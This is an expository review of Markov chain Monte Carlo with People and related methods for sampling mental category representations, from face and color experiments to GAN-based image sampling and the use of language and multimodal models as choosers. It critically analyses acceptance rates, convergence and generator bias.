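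Other researchers had been using reverse correlation, a relative of the naming task, to study mental images of faces. A computer repeatedly adds random noise to the pixels of a base face, and participants say which noisy faces look, for example, happy. The researcher then compares the average noise in the faces that looked happy with the average noise in the rest. The difference shows which changes to the base face make participants more likely to answer "happy". In the simple case above, it estimates the direction of w. It doesn't show how far the typical happy face lies in any direction, so the researcher has to decide how strongly to apply the pattern to the base face.

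Reverse correlation can also take many trials, because the noise on each trial is unrelated to earlier answers. *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* cites studies with 390 to 20,000 trials and notes that many of the seminal ones used more than 700.

Martin, Griffiths and Sanborn compared MCMCP with reverse correlation in 2012, using happy and sad faces. Hsu and colleagues, a group that includes all three, describe the comparison. The faces for MCMCP came from small gray portraits of 64 people showing about eight emotions. Principal component analysis reduced the portraits to "eigenfaces", patterns of light and dark that combine in different amounts to make a face. Those amounts were the parameters of the chains. Averaging the faces in the MCMCP chains produced a good representation of each emotion in fewer trials than reverse correlation did.

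This comparison supports the claim that MCMCP uses trials efficiently, but only for finding a good average face. It doesn't test whether the spread of the samples was right or whether a rare kind of happy face appeared as often as it should. A procedure that only moved towards the most exaggerated smile might also do well. The ratings that Hsu and colleagues later collected for average faces varied along the chains, which is some evidence that the chains explored a range of happy faces, though inconsistent choices could also have made the ratings vary.

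### A test of acceptance itself

The fish, animal and face experiments all test people's choices by the samples those choices produce. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, instead calculated how probable each acceptance should be and compared that with what people did. They used a task in which pairs of people agree on names.

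Ten pairs took part, with partners in separate rooms. Each person first sorted 15 colored circles into categories. The partners then took turns as speaker and listener. The speaker proposed one of five letters as a name for a circle, and the listener either accepted it or kept their own name. Each person made 45 of these decisions for a hard-to-sort set of colors and 45 for an easy set.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to each listener's sorting and naming to estimate how strongly the listener associated each name with each category. If the listener had put the circle in category c, the calculated probability of accepting was

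r = min(1, P(c | proposed name) / P(c | current name)).

This is the Metropolis rule. A listener who followed it exactly would accept with probability r. The line that best fitted everyone's decisions was instead

chance of accepting = 0.51 × r + 0.48.

People therefore accepted about 48% of the names that, under the rule, they should almost never accept, and about 99% of those they should always accept. Overall, the slope was clearly above zero (p < 0.001). By the p-values that Okumura and colleagues list for each person, it was significant for 18 of the 20 people on the hard colors but only 12 on the easy ones, where several listeners accepted everything. The rule also predicted decisions better than four alternatives, including a constant chance of accepting.

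This is only indirect evidence for MCMCP. Participants accepted names for a circle instead of choosing between two circles. The calculation used the Metropolis rule, and the alternatives did not include the Barker rule, which MCMCP requires. The data also provided little information about the shape of the curve between the extremes, because r was rarely between 0.2 and 0.8.

Part of the slope may also come from cases where the speaker proposes the name the listener already uses. In these cases r is exactly 1 and the listener has no reason to refuse. Such agreements would raise the acceptance rate at the top of the scale even if listeners never compared one name with another.

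The high intercept has the same form as the bias towards new items that Sanborn and colleagues modeled. Listeners behaved as if they ignored the calculated probability on about 49% of decisions and accepted the new name on nearly all of those. Sanborn and colleagues' simulation suggests that a bias of about that size in an MCMCP experiment would widen the samples but leave their peaks roughly in place. The naming game also encouraged this bias, because the instructions told partners to work together and stressed the importance of sharing names. MCMCP participants see two unlabeled items and have no partner to cooperate with, so their bias towards the new one should be much smaller.

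## Sampling categories of realistic images

The tests so far used drawings with at most nine parameters, small grayscale portraits, or fixed sets of pictures. None of these lets a chain move freely among realistic pictures, such as those of cats.

Random changes to a photograph's pixels, its most obvious parameters, don't turn one cat into another. Even a 64 by 64 color image consists of 12,288 numbers. Adding a small random amount to each gives a grainier picture of the same cat, and a chain that accepted many such changes would slowly turn the picture into static. Larger changes produce static immediately. Two cats of different breeds differ in thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, which random changes almost never reproduce.

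In 2018, Peterson and colleagues solved this by using a neural network to handle the coordination. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. After training, most lists produce an image that resembles a photograph, and similar lists usually produce similar images. The space of all possible lists is called the generator's latent space. A chain moving through this space goes from one fairly plausible image to another, and participants see only the images.

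### One trial

Suppose the question is "Which is more like a cat?" and every number in the list lies between −1 and 1, as in the second of the two experiments. A trial then has five steps:

1. The computer takes the list for the current image and picks a small change (60% of trials) or a large one (40%).
2. It adds a separate random amount to every number in the list. These amounts come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 for a small change and 0.7 for a large one.
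3. Any number that leaves the range wraps around to the other end.
4. The generator turns the new list into an image. The same list always gives the same image, so the current image appears beside it unchanged.
5. The participant picks one of the two images, and its list becomes the current one.

As with the fruits, the large changes are meant to help the chain move between separate peaks. But they are so large for this range that, once the numbers wrap around, each new value is almost equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the old value was. A large change therefore proposes a nearly random picture.

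Wrapping is more useful here than it was for stick figures. Suppose a list has 100 numbers, spread evenly over the range. A small change pushes each number over an edge only about 4% of the time, but all 100 stay inside less than 2% of the time, so automatic rejection would throw away almost every proposal.

The generator in this experiment was trained on uniformly distributed random numbers, so every part of the range was equally common in training. Many generators are trained on normally distributed numbers instead. With those, a chain may drift to lists of numbers far from the middle, which are rare in training and can produce poor images.

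### Faces

The first experiment used DCGAN, a GAN from 2015, trained on photographs of Asian faces. It ran four chains for each of four categories (male, female, happy and sad). Fifty people made 64 choices each, about 3,200 in all, or 200 per chain.

For comparison, Peterson and colleagues ran a version of reverse correlation, which they call classification images. They used the same generator and the same number of people and trials, but showed two new random faces on every trial.

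The two methods produced clearly different averages. The average happy face from MCMCP had a full smile, while the one from classification images barely showed its teeth. Thirty other people compared the averages and consistently preferred those from MCMCP in all four categories. This preference remained after another 50 people doubled the number of trials for classification images.

Doubling the trials made little difference, which isn't surprising. Suppose happiness corresponds to one direction in the latent space, and random faces follow a normal distribution along it. Someone who always picks the happier of two random faces will choose faces that are, on average, only 0.56 standard deviations happier than the mean face. More trials make the estimate of this average more precise without making the resulting face happier. In MCMCP the shifts can add up, because each choice starts from the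 previous winner. Comparing MCMCP with an exaggerated version of the happy face from classification images would have been a harder test.

### Ten kinds of object

The second experiment used BiGAN, a 2016 network trained on 1.2 million photographs of all kinds of things. It covered ten categories, split into two sets of five. Each category had four chains of about 1,040 choices each, and 650 people made 41,600 choices in total.

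The first set of categories and the rival method both came from *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues, 2014). Vondrick and colleagues generated 150,000 random points in a space of visual features, turned each into a picture, and asked online workers whether they saw, for example, a car. The pictures were noise, but the average of the ones workers called cars showed a blurry vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky. When the target was a sports ball, the average was red for workers in India and brown or orange for workers in the United States. Vondrick and colleagues link these colors to cricket, American football and basketball.

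Peterson and colleagues adapted this method to the BiGAN generator and used as many trials as for MCMCP, about 4,160 per category. In plots of the latent space, the MCMCP samples formed largely separate groups for each category, while the classification images overlapped heavily. This shows that MCMCP does better with few trials, but not how the methods would compare with 150,000, which is closer to what the classification image method was designed for.

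Participants accepted about 50% of proposals. Peterson and colleagues describe this as near the usual goal, but it is the highest rate a settled chain can have, and it is hard to reconcile with the large changes, which made up 40% of proposals and produced nearly random pictures. If a chain had settled on good pictures of fish, people should have rejected most of those pictures. For instance, if they had accepted 10% of the large changes, the overall rate could have been at most 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. A rate near 50% implies that they accepted almost half of the large changes, so the chain practically restarted about every five trials.

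The categories separated, so people weren't purely guessing. But either their preferences on most trials must have been weak, or they must have been drawn to the new picture. One possible reason is that many of the small images didn't look much like anything.

The researchers also looked for different kinds of examples within each category by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the samples. They displayed the 40 most interpretable of the 50 largest clusters for each category. These were varied and often realistic, but this selection makes the result look better than it is. Each cluster is also based on few samples, about 80 on average (4,160 samples divided among 50 clusters).

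### Sorting real photographs

Peterson and colleagues also tested the samples on real photographs. BiGAN includes a network that works in reverse, turning an image into a list of numbers that locates it in the latent space. They collected about 500 photographs per category from Flickr and used two rules to classify the photographs within each set of five categories. The nearest-mean rule assigns a photograph to the category whose average is closest. The density rule fits a distribution to each category's samples and picks the category under which the photograph is most probable. Classification images provide only an average, so only the nearest-mean rule applies to them.

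The table gives the share of each category's photographs that the rules sorted correctly. Guessing would give 0.20.

| Category | MCMCP, nearest mean | MCMCP, density | Classification images, nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Body of water | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Fish | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Flower | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Landscape | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| **First five overall** | **0.37** | **0.38** | **0.30** |
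| Bottle | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Fire hydrant | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Car | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Person | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Television | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| **Last five overall** | **0.42** | **0.35** | **0.26** |

Both MCMCP rules did better than classification images overall. Each set had about 2,500 photographs, so random variation in which photographs were chosen can't explain gaps of 0.07 or more, although new chains might have given different averages.

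Accuracy varied widely between categories. The nearest-mean rule got about five of 500 fish right, where guessing would get 100. It beat classification images in only five of the ten categories, and the density rule did so in six. The score for a single category is hard to interpret, because a rule can score well on a category just by naming it too often. A rule that called every photograph a landscape would score 1.00 for landscapes, zero for the other four categories and 0.20 overall. Overnaming may have raised some of the scores for people and televisions and lowered those for bottles and fire hydrants.

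Even the best overall result, 0.42, is modest. A person would presumably sort nearly all of the photographs correctly, so the samples contain only a small part of what people know about these categories. The test can't show whether the loss came from the generator, the reverse network, the small number of choices or the rules.

### What the generator adds to the samples

A generator, like hand-made parameters, limits what a chain can produce. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge this and the opposite problem, that a latent space full of irrelevant pictures wastes trials. They also say they can't guarantee that their chains explored enough of the space to capture whole categories.

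The generator also affects how often each kind of picture appears. Write G(z) for the image that the generator makes from list z, and s(x) for the strength of image x in the ratio rule. If the chain has converged, it visits lists in proportion to s(G(z)). The share of ginger cats among the samples is then proportional to

(volume of latent space that gives ginger cats) × (their average strength).

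The first factor is the same for every participant, and training makes it roughly match how common such pictures are in the training photographs. If these contain three times as many ginger cats as black ones, and a participant finds both equally typical, about 75% of the ginger and black cats in the samples will be ginger.

Peterson and colleagues' method avoids the bias of choosing a fixed set of photographs. The bias of the generator's training set remains, although they write that the method has no dataset bias because the images depend on participants' decisions. A researcher could estimate the remaining bias by having people label a few hundred random images from the generator. If 30% of the random cats are ginger and 10% are black, dividing the ginger share of participants' samples by 30 and the black share by 10 would roughly correct the comparison.

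Later work found this kind of bias in practice. Harrison and colleagues ran slider searches in StyleGAN, a more realistic face generator, and also had people rate the features of StyleGAN's images. They concluded that biases in the training photographs carried through to the samples and may have contributed to the large share of white faces. They recommend treating such results as exploratory and confirming them in controlled experiments that don't use the generator.

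Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, had the same problem with smiles. StyleGAN2 was trained on photographs in which too many people were smiling, and the results of early tests looked "smiley" too. They solved this by locating 2,484 real neutral faces in the latent space and building their stimuli from those.

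Photographs also differ in lighting, camera, pose and background, and a generator learns those differences. Suchow, Peterson and Griffiths (2018) therefore trained the generators in *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity* on 3,353 portraits that one artist took under nearly identical conditions. They also warn that participants may mistake a generator's flaws for features of the face.

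### Better generators

DCGAN's images had obvious flaws. In *Use of Neural Signals to Evaluate the Quality of Generative Adversarial Network* (2018), 12 people judged whether faces were real. They were right about 99.4% of DCGAN's faces, but only 70.5% of those from the newer PROGAN and 69.5% of real photographs. Suchow and colleagues had 250 people pick the real face from a pair. Participants could hardly distinguish photographs from faces made by the team's best generator at sizes up to 64 by 64 pixels.

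Much of the later work with realistic generators has used other tasks. Albohn and colleagues had each participant sort 300 generated faces as, for example, trustworthy, untrustworthy or neither, and used the answers to work out a direction in the latent space for each person. Different people's images correlated at about 0.83 for masculine and feminine faces but only about 0.53 for trustworthy and untrustworthy ones, which suggests that people agree less about trustworthiness. Only ten people provided usable data, but *Hyper-realistic reverse correlation of mental illness representations* later applied the method to 420. Albohn and colleagues also describe a later study by Peterson and others, in which more than 4,150 people made over a million judgments of 1,004 StyleGAN2 faces on 34 attributes. Other work, such as *HAIFAI* (Strohm, Bâce and Bulling, 2025), has people rank generated faces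 to reconstruct a single face they have in mind.

These methods produce convincing images, but they estimate a direction or a single face rather than a distribution. Like the BiGAN experiment, they leave open whether a chain can cover a whole natural category such as fish.

Yan and colleagues kept the two-way choice. They generated faces with a model trained on videos of 101 people moving from a neutral face to each of six expressions. The model represents expression separately from identity, so both faces on a trial can show the same person, which prevents participants from choosing a face because they prefer the person. However, the space of expressions is narrow because the training videos contain only those six.

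The image generator FLUX can draw almost any subject from a written description. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, used it with the Barker rule, but AI models made the choices instead of people. For each type of image, they trained 64 controls over the pictures and selected by hand ten that were recognizable and useful. FLUX can produce a much wider range of images than BiGAN, but keeping only ten controls narrows the range that can be sampled.

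## Making each judgement go further: sliders, screened proposals and model choosers

An MCMCP choice takes about two seconds and yields at most one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Giraffes filled about one part in 25,000 of the space in the stick-figure experiment, so a participant would need about 15 choices to reach them even if every choice halved the remaining space. Real choices are less informative, carrying at most 0.72 bits each when participants accept 20% of proposals, and some of that is noise. Most of the stick-figure chains took about 250 samples to settle.

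Some researchers have tried to get more from each judgement by asking participants for a more informative answer, or by using a model to discard proposals that are very unlikely to be chosen before participants see them. Others have replaced the participant with a model.

### One feature at a time

Harrison and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with a slider and called the method Gibbs Sampling with People (GSP), after a standard computer algorithm that updates one variable at a time. A slider with 100 positions allows 100 answers, or up to 6.6 bits. Suppose the word is "lavender" and every color has a hue, a saturation and a lightness:

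1. The computer picks a random color.
2. It shows the color above a slider that controls only the hue. The color changes as the participant moves the slider, while saturation and lightness stay fixed.
3. The participant stops where the color best matches "lavender".
4. That hue becomes part of the current color, and the next slider controls saturation.
5. After lightness, the sliders start again with hue. One round of all the features is a sweep.

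There are no proposals, so the researcher has no step size to tune. The computer reverses the slider at random on about half the trials, so a habit of dragging to the right doesn't favor high values.

The argument that this samples from a distribution starts from noisy utilities, as it did for pairs. With independent Gumbel errors at every slider position, the chance that the participant stops at position i is

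exp(γuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γuⱼ),

where the sum runs over all positions on the slider. This is the ratio rule for many options.

Let π be the distribution over whole items proportional to exp(γ × utility). If all features but one are fixed, π gives each value of the remaining feature a probability proportional to exp(γ × utility), which is the formula above. So if the current item is a draw from π, the fixed features already have the probabilities π gives them. The participant redraws the remaining feature with the probabilities π gives it when the others are fixed, so the new item is also a draw from π. This makes π the stationary distribution, and the chain converges to it from any start because every slider position has some chance of being chosen. If utility is log p(x|c), the samples follow p(x|c) raised to the power γ, as in MCMCP.

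The three giraffe figures differ only in neck length, so a slider with three positions covers them all. With γ = 1, the participant would set it to the long neck 60% of the time, whatever the current figure was. Every trial would be an independent sample, whereas with two-way choices the influence of the starting figure took about five trials to fade.

With several features, successive samples are no longer independent. If two features are normally distributed with a correlation of r, each feature's value after one sweep correlates at r² with its value after the next. This correlation is only 0.25 when r = 0.5, but it rises to 0.90 when r = 0.95, where 1,000 slider settings are equivalent to about 26 independent samples. The chain can also get trapped when the distribution has separate peaks. If the category is "fruit" and the current item is a cherry, changing shape and color one at a time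 to reach a banana means passing through an unlikely item, either a red banana or a yellow cherry.

The derivation also relies on the ratio rule for choices among more than two options, where the evidence for it is weakest. The shape of the noise matters more in these choices than it does for pairs. Suppose the errors at 100 slider positions were independent but normally distributed. The participant picks the largest of 100 impressions, so the outcome depends on the most extreme errors, which vary less than a single error does. A small difference in utility would then count about two and a half times as much as in a choice between two items, and the same person would produce samples more than a third narrower with a slider than with pairs.

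Independent errors are unrealistic anyway, since neighbouring positions look alike. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge this and add that participants may not try every position. They expect skipped positions to do little harm, because people concentrate on the good part of the slider and can judge the positions in between. This defence is fair if the aim is to find good examples of lavender, but it gives less reason to trust the spread of the samples.

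### Averaging several people's settings

In aggregated GSP, several people set the same slider from the same starting item, and the average of their settings goes into the next step. If single settings follow a normal distribution with variance s², the average of n settings has variance s²/n. Raising a normal distribution to the power n also divides its variance by n, so averaging ten settings has the same effect as multiplying γ by ten, and the samples become about a third as spread out. As n grows, the chain stops sampling and becomes an optimizer that climbs to a peak one feature at a time.

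Averaging suits researchers who want the best examples of a category. Harrison and colleagues write that they usually want as little noise as possible, but enough to keep the chain exploring. A researcher who wants the whole category distribution loses much of it by averaging. The average can also be a poor item, such as a yellow apple between red and green ones. Harrison and colleagues therefore also tried carrying forward the most popular region of the slider instead of the mean.

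Averaging helps much less with two-way choices. Having ten people vote on each pair makes the outcome more consistent, but the vote still yields at most one bit of information.

### The color comparison

Harrison and colleagues compared the methods on eight words: chocolate, cloud, eggshell, grass, lavender, lemon, strawberry and sunset. Each method had five chains of 30 steps per word, and each chain passed from person to person. Of the 422 participants, 57 made two-way choices, 53 used single sliders and 312 used sliders in the aggregated version, which averaged ten settings per step. Another 322 people then rated from 1 to 4 how well each color matched its word.

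The GSP colors reached higher ratings than the MCMCP colors, and did so in fewer steps. Aggregation raised the ratings further, at ten times the number of judgements. Harrison and colleagues then checked whether the comparison had been unfair to MCMCP:

| Possible objection | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders take longer than choices | Compared ratings by total participant time | Single-slider GSP still ahead |
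| The proposals had the wrong width | Five widths, 153 people | Little difference in quality |
| The question had the wrong wording | Three wordings, 190 people | No systematic difference by eye |
| MCMCP had no aggregation | Ten votes per choice, 302 people | A small improvement |
| Researchers usually average MCMCP samples | Averaged the colors after the first six steps | Better, but still wrong for chocolate, eggshell and lavender |

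Samples near a category's peak get higher ratings, so GSP might have scored higher by exploring less. To test this, the researchers had people rate 4,000 random colors and compared the ratings with the distribution of hues from each method. The MCMCP samples had extra peaks in the wrong places, such as red for grass and blue for lemon, and wider exploration of the category wouldn't explain those errors.

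The misplaced peaks seem to come from chains that had not finished burn-in. Hue is a circle of 360 degrees, so a random starting hue is on average 90 degrees from the target. The standard proposals had a standard deviation of 30. If participants accept a third of them, 30 trials give ten moves, which typically take a random walk about 95 degrees from its start. Many chains would have only just reached the target, or not reached it. The same step was 8% of the range for hue but 30% for saturation and lightness, and the width check varied all three together. Unlike the fruit experiment, none of the versions mixed small steps with occasional large jumps.

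So the study is strong evidence that sliders find good colors much sooner, but it provides little evidence on whether long, well-tuned MCMCP chains would end up with a worse distribution. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that MCMCP may be better in some domains.

### Voices and faces

GSP has also worked with more features than the three that describe color. Harrison and colleagues used it to study pleasant chords and emotional speech. In the speech study, 110 people adjusted seven features of recordings of three neutral sentences, including speed, pitch and how much the loudness wavered, until the speaker sounded angry, happy or sad. Each person completed two chains of 21 settings, or three sweeps through the seven features. Sad speech came out slow with a narrow pitch range, happy speech fast and high with a wide range, and angry speech fast and low with a falling pitch.

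Another 161 people rated the results on a four-point scale. The intended emotion scored about 0.9 points higher than the other two, and the ratings stopped rising after the first sweep. A version that passed each chain between people gave similar results, so remembering one's earlier settings doesn't seem to have mattered much. Every chain began with the unaltered recording, because random settings often sounded unrealistic. Agreement between chains is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than it would be if they had started far apart.

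For faces, the features came from StyleGAN, the realistic generator whose training photographs biased the samples. Harrison and colleagues reduced its latent space to the ten directions in which its faces vary most and let each range up to two standard deviations from the mean. They ran three chains of 50 steps for each of six words: attractive, fun, intelligent, serious, trustworthy and youthful. The experiment had 293 participants, and each step used the average of five settings. After one sweep of the ten features, the faces already fitted the words well, according to 179 raters. Because of the averaging, the faces come from near a peak in people's judgements and are not a fair sample of everything people would call, for example, trustworthy.

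### When a slider is the wrong tool

A slider needs a feature that varies smoothly, which a fixed set of photographs, like the real faces that Hsu and colleagues used, doesn't have. Moving the slider must also make a difference people can see or hear, or the trial is wasted. Many of the numbers that control an image generator have barely visible effects on their own.

Even with suitable features, a sweep takes one trial per feature. For a face described by 157 numbers, a participant would need 157 trials to set each number once, while MCMCP changes all of them on every trial. A slider with 40 positions also needs 40 images or recordings, while a choice needs only one new item. Sharing each slider among several people reduces the number of items needed per judgement, which is one practical reason for aggregation. With sounds or long texts, the participant must take in one position after another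 and remember the best, so comparing two may be easier.

### Letting a model screen the proposals

Another way to save trials is to keep the two-way choice and improve the proposals. Yan, Chater, Tsvetkov and Sanborn developed a version of MCMCP with a gatekeeper, a neural network that already has a rough model of the category, such as happy faces. The computer proposes only faces that the network rates as plausible. Their most recent version draws each proposal directly from the gatekeeper's distribution, G, regardless of the current face.

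These proposals are not symmetric, so the chain no longer samples the participant's distribution p. Let π be the distribution it does sample. Detailed balance requires that, for any two faces x and y,

π(x) × G(y) × p(y) / (p(x) + p(y)) = π(y) × G(x) × p(x) / (p(x) + p(y)).

The sum p(x) + p(y) cancels, which leaves

π(x) / π(y) = p(x)G(x) / (p(y)G(y)).

The chain therefore samples in proportion to p × G. The same result holds if the computer makes symmetric proposals and the gatekeeper applies its own Barker rule to each one before the participant sees it. A proposal must then pass both the gatekeeper and the participant, so their acceptance probabilities multiply. When the gatekeeper rejects a proposal, the computer must count the current face again, as it does for proposals outside the edges of the space.

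Dividing each sample's weight by G recovers p. The three giraffe figures illustrate this with a gatekeeper that somewhat undervalues long necks and overvalues medium ones:

| | Long neck | Medium neck | Short neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, p | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Gatekeeper, G | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Samples, in proportion to p × G | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Samples after dividing by G | 60% | 30% | 10% |

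Even if the gatekeeper matched the participant perfectly, with G equal to p, the uncorrected samples would follow p² rather than p, like samples from a participant with a choice sharpness of 2.

Reweighting can't restore an item that the gatekeeper never proposes. If G is zero for short necks, no short neck enters the chain. Very small values of G are almost as bad. Suppose the gatekeeper gives short necks a probability of 0.1%, medium necks 40% and long necks 59.9%. Short necks then make up about one sample in 4,800. In 500 independent samples there will most likely be none, and the estimate for short necks will be zero instead of 10%. If one does turn up, its weight of 1,000 makes the estimate about 52%. A gatekeeper that occasionally proposes an item at random would limit the damage, though each random proposal uses up a trial.

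A stricter gatekeeper therefore saves more trials, but it can also obscure more about participants with unusual ideas. For example, someone who pictures a happy face with closed lips could appear to share the common view because the network shows them only open smiles.

### Faster chains for individuals

In *Exploring human representations of facial affect by integrating a deep generative model*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2023) recovered one person's representations of happy and sad faces in a single session of fewer than 150 trials. Earlier experiments with faces had needed thousands of choices, chained across participants, to get a representative average for each emotion. In preliminary results a year later, Yan and colleagues found that most of the guided chains converged within one session.

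*Quickly recovering comprehensive individual mental representations of facial affect* (Yan, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2024) reports a fuller test, comparing the gatekeeper method with basic MCMCP and other variants in 90 participants. The gatekeeper version converged in about ten minutes, substantially faster than the rest, and produced more representative faces. By comparison, the early stick-figure and fruit experiments took each participant at least five hours.

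The gatekeeper's screening does not account for all of the gain over basic MCMCP. The gatekeeper was a variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses images into short lists of numbers and rebuilds them. According to an abstract from the conference session *Mental Representation*, it described an expression with three numbers, while the basic version searched a space of 157 dimensions. Cherep and colleagues cite a result that a random walk's convergence time grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the smaller space alone could have made the chains about 50 times faster.

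Convincing faces are also weak evidence that a gatekeeper chain has captured a person's ideas. Someone who clicks at random has a flat p, so p × G is just G, and the chain still produces the convincing happy faces that the network generates. Tests of individual differences are more informative, because one network can't by itself explain why two people's samples differ. Yan, Tsvetkov and colleagues found substantial differences between participants in a separate categorization task. Their model captured these differences and extended them to real faces outside its training set.

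### GPT-4 chooses colors

With a gatekeeper, a person still makes the final choice. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) gave that choice to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They used six of the eight color words and presented each color to GPT-4 only as three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness.

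They tried four ways of eliciting GPT-4's idea of the color of, for example, a strawberry. In direct prompting, GPT-4 gave a color code outright. In direct sampling, it answered yes or no to random colors. In the MCMC version, it chose between the current color and a proposal, which was a small step away on 90% of trials and completely random on the rest. In the Gibbs version, it filled in one missing number in the color code. The three sampling methods each ran for 500 steps in four separate chains.

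The researchers compared the results with the human colors from Harrison and colleagues' aggregated sliders. They divided the color space into 1,800 boxes and measured the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Word | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | MCMC | Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | **0.85** | 0.95 |
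| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | **0.95** | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | **0.80** | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | **0.98** | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | **0.87** |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | **0.81** | 0.97 |

The MCMC version came closest to people on four of the six words, and its most common color was also nearest to the human one on four. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it approximates most of the human distributions notably better than the other methods. That is true as a ranking, but the distances are close to the maximum, so by this measure GPT-4's colors hardly overlapped with people's.

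Part of the gap probably comes from how the colors were compared. Five human chains of 30 steps give 150 colors per word, far too few to estimate a distribution over 1,800 boxes. Averaging also made the human colors much less varied than one person's would be, while the researchers did nothing to narrow GPT-4's. It would be fairer to compare GPT-4's colors with unaveraged human samples, using larger boxes.

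The Gibbs chains usually settled within ten steps and the MCMC chains took longer, as with people. But the two methods' final distances from the human colors differed, by 0.16 for lavender. If GPT-4 had one distribution for each word, chose between colors by the ratio rule and filled in missing numbers with the probabilities given by that distribution, both methods would have converged to it. Unless some of the chains were still unsettled, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Zhu and colleagues treat the ratio rule as an assumption and stress that the method works only as far as a model's answers fit that rule.

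### Answers that fit no single distribution

The mismatch may arise because a language model's answers to different questions can be inconsistent. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) studies this problem for models that repeatedly fill in one attribute of an object, such as a cat's breed, age or coat, given the others.

Suppose breeds and coats each come in two types that usually go together. Given the breed, the model picks the matching coat 90% of the time. Given the coat, it picks each breed half the time, whichever coat it is. No single distribution over cats can produce both sets of answers. If the computer chooses at random which question to ask next, the chain still settles into a stable distribution, and breed and coat match in 70% of the samples, the average of 90% and 50%. If the questions alternate, the match rate is 90% after each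 coat question and 50% after each breed question.

Choi and colleagues describe the stationary distribution as a compromise among the model's answers. The same must be true of people using sliders if their settings for one feature are inconsistent with their settings for another. A researcher can test for this by changing the order of the sliders, since a person with one consistent distribution should produce the same distribution of samples whatever the slider order.

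Choi and colleagues also tested whether the compromise is useful. They had models with 8 and 32 billion parameters judge whether proposed answers to questions were true, first all in one pass and then by repeatedly revising each judgement in light of the others. With 64 judgements at a time, revision raised the smaller model's accuracy on answers to school mathematics problems from 79% to 89%. This suggests that the revised judgements make better use of the information in the model. These runs don't test the ratio rule, because the model answered directly instead of choosing between two options. The researchers also chose the burn-in by their own judgement, without checks such as R̂.

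They propose two ways of using choices instead. The first is the Barker rule, with the model choosing the more plausible of two values. The second is a bet, which needs no randomness from the model. The computer draws a random stake V between $0 and $100, and the model decides whether to risk V on the new value being more plausible, for a payout of $100. A model that gives the new value a 70% chance of being more plausible should accept any stake below $70. Since 70% of stakes are below $70, it accepts the new value 70% of the time, as the Barker rule requires, even though its threshold is fixed.

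The 8-billion-parameter model seemed to accept or reject bets at random. A larger model that reasoned step by step did somewhat better. Choi and colleagues also found that the version of the small model trained to follow instructions was biased when drawing from simple distributions, such as whole numbers from 0 to 99, and that this bias carried over into its Gibbs samples. They note that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can distort a model's probabilities, so a commercial chatbot's choices may not follow the ratio rule with γ = 1.

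A researcher has more control over the noise in a model's choices than in a person's. Language models have a temperature setting that divides the log odds of each possible next word. If the model answers with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles γ. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1, so the choices reflected the probabilities GPT-4 had learned. A higher temperature would produce the "hot" chains that Sanborn and colleagues suggested for crossing between separate peaks. These chains are hard to produce with people.

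### Models that look at images

In the largest of these studies, by Cherep and colleagues, multimodal models (which take images as well as text) judged pictures from the generator FLUX. The researchers first considered giving the models a slider, as in GSP. But the models moved it back and forth, tried its limits and took smaller and smaller steps, and every new position required another image. So the researchers combined the two methods. The computer changes one of the ten controls to a random value, the model chooses between the old picture and the new one, and the computer then moves on to the next control.

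This design requires the ratio rule to hold only for pictures that differ in a single control. Cherep and colleagues consider that more plausible than the full rule, since models judge less reliably when several things differ at once. They still assume the rule without establishing it. In their main check, they predict that a model will accept a new value if it is at least as common in the chain as the current one. This tests whether the more probable value tends to win, but not whether it wins as often as the ratio rule requires.

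Four models each judged 23 qualities, including how trustworthy a face looked and how easily one could sit on an object. Every combination had ten chains of 2,000 choices. Glasses were the strongest cue for intelligent, hardworking and serious faces, and smiling was the strongest for fun and trustworthy ones. The chains converged much better for some models than for others. The table gives the range of the medians across the four types of picture:

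| Model | Median R̂ | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02–1.11 | 23–42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.03–1.20 | 20–37% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 1.08–1.60 | 8–21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.15–1.56 | 7–20% |

None of these medians meets the limit of 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. For Qwen and Gemini, at least half of the controls for artistic style had an R̂ above 1.5, so their chains were still in different places after 2,000 choices. Cherep and colleagues suggest that these two models have more decisive preferences, which would make them reject most random proposals. In the terms used for people, their γ may be high, and a chain with a high γ easily gets stuck on the first peak it finds. Small steps didn't help, since with normally distributed proposals the median R̂ for faces was often above 1.5 and in one case above 7.

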